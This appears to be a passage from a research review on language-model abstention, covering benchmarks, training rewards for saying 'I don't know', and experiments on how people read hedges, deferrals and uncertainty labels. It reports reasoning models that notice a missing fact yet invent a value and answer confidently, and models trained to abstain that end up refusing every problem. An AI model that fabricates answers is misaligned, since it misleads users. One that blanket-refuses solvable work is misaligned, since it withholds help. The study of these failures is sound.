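AbstentionBench labels every question as either answerable or unanswerable. If a model says "I don't know" to an answerable question that it would have got wrong, its abstention precision falls, whereas the same reply avoids a penalty under Kalai and colleagues' scoring. AbstentionBench mainly measures whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. Wagner found that this needs a different signal from recognising a likely mistake.

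### Reasoning models and the habit of answering

A *reasoning model* learns to write out long working before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they had been made, and found that the extra training made them worse at noticing a missing fact. Abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy.

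Allowing the reasoning models to reason for longer generally made their answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. In a separate comparison of successive training stages, abstention recall fell after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

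Model size made almost no difference in the 2025 tests, which included Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision.

Later work found the same weakness in newer models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, with ordinary versions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining, though this difference came from only four of the six pairs.

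Within the first quarter of their working, the reasoning models typically identified that a fact was missing, but they continued. Some estimated the missing number and calculated with it. In a small experiment with 83 people and 24 questions, the participants were better than the models at recognising when to abstain. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Letting models search for evidence can also make them abstain less. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered their abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

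One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Its abstention rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent, while the other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high also had only a slight effect, increasing accuracy from 74.1 to 74.6 per cent and reducing abstention from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent.

Pan and colleagues, university researchers working independently of the developers, tested three commercial models on one AbstentionBench dataset for each reason to abstain. The table gives abstention recall in per cent. They published these figures in 2026, and newer models have since replaced all three.

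| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100.0 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| False premise | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| Out-of-date knowledge | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |
| Subjective answer | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Missing context | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| Unclear intention | 100.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |

No model was best throughout, and each gave a definite answer to at least a third of the questions with a false premise. The question sets were probably small. For example, the percentages for subjective questions are consistent with a set of only 14.

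The low figures for out-of-date knowledge may also be misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the training cutoff of the models they tested. If a newer model has learned the new answer and gives it, the benchmark will still count that reply as a failure to abstain unless someone has updated the labels.

Gemini 3's accuracy of 50 per cent on subjective questions must come from wrong answers, perhaps to only a few questions. Pan and colleagues blame excessive abstention, but they report an abstention precision of 100 per cent on these questions, which means that the model never abstained on an answerable one.

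### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

The choice of points matters even more during training than in a test. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, a model gains nothing by abstaining.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for success, *c* points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Subtracting *c* from each score and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*), which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of *c*. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 4 for a mistake.

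Training a model directly on these rewards can make it abstain every time. At the start of training, it solves few problems, so it earns more by abstaining than by trying. It then abstains more often, until it makes too few attempts for training to reinforce the successful ones. A small model trained on mathematics with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a maze task, a model that earned 0.3 or more for retreating to a safe square always retreated, while one that earned 0.1 stopped retreating altogether.

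Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, avoids this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of avoiding a mistake)

The logarithm falls steeply as a chance approaches zero, so a model that almost never succeeds still gets a strong push towards success. Suppose the model has a fixed chance *q* of solving a problem when it tries. If *q* is at least *c*, the formula's value is highest when the model always tries. If *q* is lower than *c*, the value is highest when the model tries (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, that is 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the model enough attempts to improve.

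One model with 4 billion parameters was trained to follow instructions at five levels of caution. The least cautious instruction was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced mistakes from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

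That loss amounts to at least 15 per cent of the correct answers, because if 79.1 per cent of all answers were wrong, at most 20.9 per cent were right. But the cautious setting avoided about 23 mistakes for every correct answer it lost, which is worthwhile unless mistakes are almost harmless.

But the model still answered too often for its setting. It answered 8.9 per cent of problems wrongly and at most 17.8 per cent correctly, so at least a third of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 4, it would score at most 17.8 − 4 × 8.9 = −17.8 points per hundred problems, while abstaining every time would score 0.

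The caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the same model's average F1 was 0.472 at a low level of caution and 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. But as calculated earlier, a model that always abstains gets 0.67 if half of the questions are unanswerable, so we can't tell from F1 alone how well the model chose when to abstain.

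Rewarding caution can increase successes. In the game Minesweeper, where a player can stop before hitting a mine, a reward of 0.5 for playing safe raised successes from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent and reduced losses from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that avoiding risky moves kept the game in positions from which the model could still win.

### Do models lose correct answers?

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for stopping soon after it first mentions that information is missing. The reward starts at 0.5, rises by 0.5 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and falls by half the share of the working that comes after that first mention. If a model writes 20 sentences, mentions a missing timetable in the fifth and then rightly abstains, that share is 15/20 and the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstained and stopped after the sixth sentence instead, the reward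 would be about 0.92.

This training raised abstention recall by 17.5 points across four models, according to the paper's results, though its summary gives the gain as 14.7 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding only the final outcome lowered it by 2 points and also improved abstention, so the clearest benefit of the more elaborate reward is that it reduces unnecessary work.

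Whether the training helps users depends on what they ask. It gained 17.5 points on unanswerable questions and lost 3 points on answerable ones, so it removes more correct answers than it adds justified abstentions if fewer than about 15 per cent of questions are unanswerable. Even then, it could be worthwhile if an invented answer does more harm than a missing one. The gain may be smaller elsewhere because about 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable and the training and test questions came from the same two collections.

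Pan and colleagues adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. Their method, TIAR, builds on TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. TIAR samples eight replies to each question and calculates *p*, the share of attempted answers that are right. It then adds 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for abstaining, which raises the signal by 1 if every attempt is wrong, lowers it by 1 if every attempt is right, and leaves it unchanged if half are right.

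A Llama model's average accuracy was 72.6 per cent with TIAR and 72.7 per cent with TruthRL, so the adjustment barely reduced accuracy. But Pan and colleagues don't compare either figure with the model's accuracy before training, so we can't tell from these figures whether learning to abstain made it answer fewer questions correctly.

The improvement in abstention is also doubtful. TIAR had a higher F1 on 17 of 31 sets of questions, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about 36 per cent of the time. The results come from a single training run. Pan and colleagues claim that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and categories in which TIAR did best with only one of the two models tested.

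Zhang and colleagues separate two effects of abstention training, better answers and better choices about which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects 6 of those mistakes but makes 2 new ones, and it withholds 20 answers, 15 of which would have been wrong. It now gives 80 answers with 40 − 4 − 15 = 21 mistakes, a risk of 26 per cent. If a test reported only the lower risk, readers would attribute all of the improvement to abstention, although some of it comes from better answers.

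They applied this method to TruthRL, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3 per cent of the answers that the trained models withheld would have been wrong. An untrained model with a semantic-entropy cut-off did just as well, at 84.6 per cent, when it answered the same share of questions. The trained models still had lower risk because their answers were more accurate.

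Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model only to answer correctly, then add a separate confidence cut-off. The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points before the cut-off removed any answers. With confidence scores from a probe, the method's average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, where risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two, risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

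The stronger argument for a separate cut-off is that a company can change it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with three different TruthRL rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and a lower reward for abstaining did not always make a model answer more. A company that wants more caution about foreign travel than about local taxis could set a different cut-off for each. GracefulRL also allows some adjustment through the prompt's wording, but only if the developer has trained the model to follow it.

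## Do people's beliefs follow the labels?

With better scoring and training, a model can learn when to abstain, but that helps only if people interpret the abstention correctly. An employee who sees "indeterminate" beside "The limit is 60 euros" should neither believe the claim nor reject it. But they might think the label means the claim is probably true, or that it is a polite way of saying the claim is false.

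The evidence comes from related experiments, in which people read fact checks in prose, phrases such as "I'm not sure", or a message that an AI had declined to decide. None of the participants saw the three labels. Most of the models used are several generations old. Their age matters less here than in tests of ability, because the experiments measure how people react to wording, but newer models write differently and make different mistakes.

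### A fact-checker that is often unsure

The experiment that comes closest to testing a three-way verdict is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others decided whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open that fact check. The researchers collected these responses in March 2023. A year later, at reviewers' request, they added people who saw fact checks by humans.

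The researchers produced the AI fact checks by asking ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true. Three of the researchers then sorted its replies into true, unsure and false.

| ChatGPT's reply | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The main measure was *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 60 per cent of the true headlines and 35 per cent of the false ones scores 25 points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered average discernment by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18.06 points.

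The AI fact checks did harm in two cases. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. DeVerna and colleagues report no other significant change in belief, even for the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT identified correctly. The two harmful cases cover six of the 40 headlines but account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points.

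The rise in belief is a warning for anyone designing an "indeterminate" label, but it comes from two headlines. Its uncertainty range, from 1.7 to 16.4 points, mainly reflects differences among participants. If ChatGPT's reply about one of the headlines was unusually encouraging, the effect might disappear with other headlines.

Participants also read prose rather than a label. When unsure, ChatGPT often began with "It is possible that" and then said it had no information on whether the event had happened. A hurried reader could take the opening words as mild support. The word "indeterminate" alone does not suggest support, though people could still misread it.

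The result is also harder to interpret because 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Someone who knew the counts in the table should have given an "unsure" headline an 87 per cent chance of being true, compared with 50 per cent for a headline picked at random. That person would have had good reason to believe all the "unsure" headlines more strongly, including the two false ones.

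But nobody told the participants about this pattern, and they don't seem to have worked it out. If they had, belief should also have risen for the 13 true headlines, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change for those. The researchers also point out that their result conflicts with earlier work in which people took uncertain fact checks to mean "false".

The 18-point gain can't show that people trust humans more than AI, because participants who saw the human fact checks weren't told who had written them. Unlike ChatGPT's, each human fact check also opened with an explicit verdict, such as "The above claim is True", and commented on whether the publisher was trustworthy. The verdicts were always right, and the headlines were a year older when participants saw the human fact checks.

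Almost all of the gain came from true headlines. Belief in them rose by 15.63 points, while belief in false ones fell by only about 2.4. Fact checks in this experiment helped mainly by confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three. Its uncertainty about 13 others probably did little harm, but it lost most of the available benefit. A company whose checker labels many true claims indeterminate can expect the same loss.

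People who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact checks did no better, and their discernment was almost unchanged. Those who opened the fact check on a false headline were 28 to 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left it closed, even if ChatGPT had correctly called it false. They may have opened fact checks for headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the fact checks misled them. People were also less likely to believe a true headline unwelcome to their party if ChatGPT was unsure about it, but this was so whether or not they had opened the fact check.

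Willingness to share followed a similar pattern, rising by 9.77 points for false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about and by 11.09 points for true headlines that it confirmed.

A direct test of the labels would give everyone the same AI answers and randomly vary what appears beside them: nothing, one of two labels, one of three labels, or a sentence of explanation. It would need many indeterminate claims, both true and false, so that the result didn't depend on just two claims. The test should also tell one group how often claims with each label turn out to be true. If that group's beliefs were much more accurate, the labels would need to appear with those rates.

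### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, varied the wording of uncertainty in AI answers. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers attributed to "AI system A", which the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search assistant, in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were right.

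In two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | No AI answers | AI answers, no hedges | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half |
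|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less and answered more questions correctly than people who saw AI answers without hedges. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Participants who never saw an AI answer answered the most questions correctly, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

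Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person wording works better is less firmly supported than it seems, because they found no significant difference between the two wordings in agreement or accuracy. First-person hedges clearly reduced people's desire to use the system, but the wordings did not clearly differ on any other measure.

In a further analysis, which they describe as exploratory, the researchers separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct.

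| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| An answer in the group without hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group: an answer without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group: an answer with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group: an answer without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group: an answer with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

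First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and impersonal ones ("it's not clear") seem to work differently. People who saw some first-person hedges were better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge, with 43.6 per cent correct against 33.0 per cent in the group without hedges. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers, but they had a larger effect than first-person hedges on the answers that carried them. The first-person wording may have made people doubt the system, while the impersonal wording made them doubt the particular answer. The estimates come from separate statistical models and have wide margins of error, so this pattern is not established and needs to be tested again.

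The second effect is the useful one for a label on individual claims, but it can also reduce accuracy. An impersonal hedge lowered the share of correct responses by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong, so it raises accuracy overall only if fewer than about 57 per cent of the answers carrying it are right. First-person hedges lowered the share by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, so their limit is about 74 per cent.

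Models may well exceed the lower limit. When Ling and colleagues made models answer the logic questions they had marked "Unknown", 66 per cent of the answers were right. If people reacted to those answers as they did to the medical ones, impersonal hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 2.6 points, because they would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 believed the AI couldn't answer the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few gave reasons that would make a hedge easy to ignore, such as avoiding liability or appearing more human.

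The wording also affected what people blamed for the uncertainty. About 52 per cent of those who saw impersonal hedges blamed unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw first-person hedges. Only 7 per cent of the impersonal group blamed the AI's limits, compared with 21 per cent of the first-person group. "Indeterminate" is supposed to describe the evidence, so "The travel policy doesn't make this clear" should convey it better than "I'm not sure". "I'm not sure" suits a checker that has the evidence but can't work out what follows from it.

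### What readers infer from an explanation

When an answer has no hedge, readers have to judge it by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgments with the models' own confidence. The 301 participants read AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

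The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. The table shows how well each separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations included little of it. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting wrong answers to exam questions.

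Readers also thought the exam answers were right more often than they were. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected more correct answers. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

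In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates followed these words closely for all three models. The explanations also came in three lengths: long, short, or just the answer and the statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at recognising right answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

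An explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a label. If an assistant marks "The limit is 60 euros" indeterminate, then adds a paragraph about typical taxi fares, the employee could end up more convinced of the limit than if they had seen only the label. The experiment didn't test labels, but it gives a good reason to keep the text around an indeterminate claim short.

The researchers had assigned the statements of confidence without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, they kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. When the model's confidence was low, for example, they kept the estimates of people who had seen "I am not sure" and discarded the rest. In the remaining responses, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the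 first experiment.

This was a simulation, since nobody used an assistant whose hedges they could rely on. With practice, people might learn to trust such hedges and do better still. But the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence using the same responses, which can make a result look better than it is, though they report that the exact boundaries made little difference.

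Matching the wording to the model's confidence made participants' beliefs more accurate, but it didn't improve the answers they chose on the exam questions. They gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39 per cent. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. The employee with the taxi is in the same position until they call the finance department.

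### Does "very likely" mean the same to a model and a reader?

Matching hedges to confidence works only if the model and the reader attach similar probabilities to the same words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models and people attach to 115 expressions. The human values come from older psychology studies in which people translated such expressions into numbers. The table gives some of the values for GPT-4o.

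| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On these figures, a reader who sees "very likely" would expect the answer to be right about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's figure for the phrase is much lower, but the two columns measure different things. Duan and colleagues worked out GPT-4o's figures from its answers to a set of science questions, not by asking the model what it meant by each phrase. They gave each phrase a number, averaged the numbers for all the phrases in an answer, and adjusted the numbers until the averages predicted, as well as possible, which answers were right.

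Some of the fitted values are hard to take literally. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that answers hedged with that word are always wrong. Six of the 11 phrases the researchers list share just two values, which suggests that the method had too few examples to tell them apart. The comparison shows that GPT-4o's hedges are a poor guide to accuracy when people read them in the usual way, but the size of each gap is very uncertain.

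The usual reading has some use. When Duan and colleagues applied the human values to answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the values separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the score was 0.41. A score below 0.5 means that the more confident wording tends to go with the wrong answers.

A reader might be able to adjust to a model that uses words oddly if it always uses them in the same way, for example by learning that its "very likely" means about one chance in three. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are consistent enough for this on 11 sets of questions.

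They measured confidence by sampling. Suppose an assistant writes "I think the limit is 60 euros", and three of ten further answers to the same question contradict this. The confidence in that sentence is then 0.7. They averaged these scores over every sentence containing "I think" to get the phrase's value for that model and set of questions. As with any measure of self-agreement, a high value doesn't mean the answers are right.

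The values were fairly accurate for new questions from the same set. For GPT-5, the confidence in a sentence differed from the value of its phrase by 0.11 on average. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one set of questions to another, the average difference rose to 0.26. An employee who has learned what "I think" means in answers about expenses could therefore badly misjudge what it means in answers about tax law.

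Gemini 3.1 Pro looks steadier, with differences of 0.08 and 0.12. But its values for different phrases were also close together, so a reader would learn little from whether it used "I think" or "perhaps".

Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the distinction between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. Liu and Cohan measured the similarity of the rankings on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When they left out the sentences without hedges, the similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

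This is a reason to use a few coarse labels rather than many phrases that express doubt. If a model's choice among "probably", "likely" and "I believe" carries little stable information, readers shouldn't have to interpret it. A company could remove such phrases and instead assign labels using a tested cut-off on a confidence score. If the model picks whichever label sounds right, "supported" may mean different things in different subjects, as "very likely" does.

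### When an AI leaves the decision to a person

An indeterminate verdict leaves the decision to the reader. Researchers who simulate this usually assume that people decide as they would without any AI. Two experiments tested that assumption. Both told people that an AI had declined to decide, though neither used a language model.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had *deferred* on all 80 photographs, meaning that its confidence was too low and it left the decision to a person. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. The last two figures in the table follow from averages the researchers report.

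| Message with the photograph | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult, and looked more carefully. The researchers didn't record how long people spent on each photograph, so this explanation is a guess.

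Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time. When it was wrong, showing only its prediction lowered people's accuracy to 41.9 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent with the other messages. Photographs that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too, so wrong predictions usually came on the photographs people were least able to judge for themselves.

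The last row of the table is the closest to an indeterminate label beside a visible claim, like "60 euros" with a warning. Seeing the prediction lowered people's accuracy, and adding the warning raised it only to about the level they reached with no message at all. They were most accurate with the warning alone. That fits Do and Geyer's finding that people judged more accurately when false facts were removed than when they were highlighted. The differences are only a few points, though, and Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with the task and people's expertise.

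Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect among 259 doctors and other clinicians. The clinicians read cases of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and decided separately whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. Such a patient may have one, several or none of these conditions.

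Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition, including the wrong scores. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide all the wrong scores and a few right ones. These clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden score, and could still see the scores for the patient's other conditions.

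For conditions where the AI's score was mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw the score. Hiding the score reversed part of this drop, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI. This effect was strongest among those who hadn't used AI in their clinical work before.

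The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people ignore an AI that abstains. The clinicians may have treated the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, especially when the AI had marked other conditions as likely. The researchers note that leaving a condition untreated may harm these patients more than treating one they don't have.

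Labels on separate claims create the same layout. Suppose the assistant marks "The company reimburses taxis when no public transport runs" as supported and "It will reimburse your taxi at 23:40" as indeterminate. The employee may read "indeterminate" as "no" and wait for a bus when none is running. Explaining the labels in advance might not prevent this. Before they saw any deferrals, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

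## Do labels lead people to check, or to stop checking?

An employee who reads "indeterminate" as "no" can still correct the mistake by looking up the bus timetable. A label that prompts them to check it is useful even if they misread the label at first, but a label they understand perfectly can do harm if it makes them feel that somebody has already dealt with the matter.

Experiments on these labels measure whether people agree with the AI, whether they check it, and whether they end up with the right answer. A result on one of these measures doesn't establish the others. The employee may agree with the assistant because the finance department confirmed the limit, or reject the limit without calling anyone. They may also open the right document and misread it.

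### Scores for answers, steps and words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured all three. They gave 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and half of them were wrong. Participants could open links in the AI's answers or search the web before giving their own answers.

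One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The other three each saw a different display:

- A single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- A diagram of the reasoning, with arguments for and against the main claim and a percentage on each. The model stated these percentages too, and the researchers then adjusted them.
- Red shading on individual words, based on token probabilities. Participants could set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words were shaded.

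| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answer right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

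Shading the words raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose about equally for right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy hardly changed. If the model were right nine times in ten, the same increase in agreement would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points. Whether more agreement helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement but reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent in the group with no display (odds ratio 0.42). They searched the web on 24.7 per cent of questions, compared with 34.2 per cent (odds ratio 0.81). They were more likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer, at 74.3 per cent compared with 67.5 per cent (odds ratio 1.87), but were less confident in their own answers, by 0.40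 standard deviations.

The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Villavicencio and colleagues report that the diagram group clicked links on 11.8 per cent of questions when the AI was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong, so the group's average can't be 31.8 per cent. The drop itself is more believable, because clicks, searches and people's own accounts all point the same way. No other measure supports the rise in agreement from the shaded words. The researchers compared three displays with no display on about ten outcomes, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance.

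They see the reduced checking as a risk, because people may treat the diagram as a substitute for an outside source. But the reduction may have done little harm. In their study, people with the diagram searched on 15.7 per cent of questions when the AI was right and 33.9 per cent when it was wrong. The second figure is almost the same as the average for people with no display, so nearly all of the reduction seems to have come on questions where the AI was right and a search was least needed. People with the diagram also accepted no more wrong answers than people with no display.

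But the display did not save them time, since the groups took about equally long. The AI's right and wrong answers were also to different questions, and people may have searched more on some questions for reasons unrelated to the diagram.

The experiment can't show how much detail a display should have, because the three displays also differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, and only the diagram gave people arguments against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and that using one method for all three would have made the displays unrealistic. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a comparison of three products, but a company still can't tell whether scoring each step without the diagram would reduce searching.

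### Putting the documents beside the verdict

People may check more if checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 participants eight claims each from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, a certainty score and, for two of the three groups, an explanation. On the same screen, participants could click to open each of the two documents the verdict was based on.

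In early trials, the researchers asked people whether the claim was true. People read the documents and ignored the AI, so in the main experiment the researchers had participants choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with five minutes for each claim. The experiment therefore shows when people accepted a verdict, but not whether they would have reached the right one themselves.

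One group's explanations gave reasons for the verdict, and another's gave reasons for the certainty score, such as a conflict between the documents. The third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Based the decision on the documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
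| Based it on the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Based it on the verdict | 37.5% | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| Based it on the certainty score | 34.8% | 31.0% | 27.1% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. That is far more checking than in studies that use links, but ease of access may not be the only reason. The participants' task was to judge the AI, and the researchers had told them that the documents were reasonably reliable.

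People given explanations read much less, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts. Perhaps people with an explanation needed only one document to confirm it. Several wrote that they noticed errors when the explanation didn't match the document.

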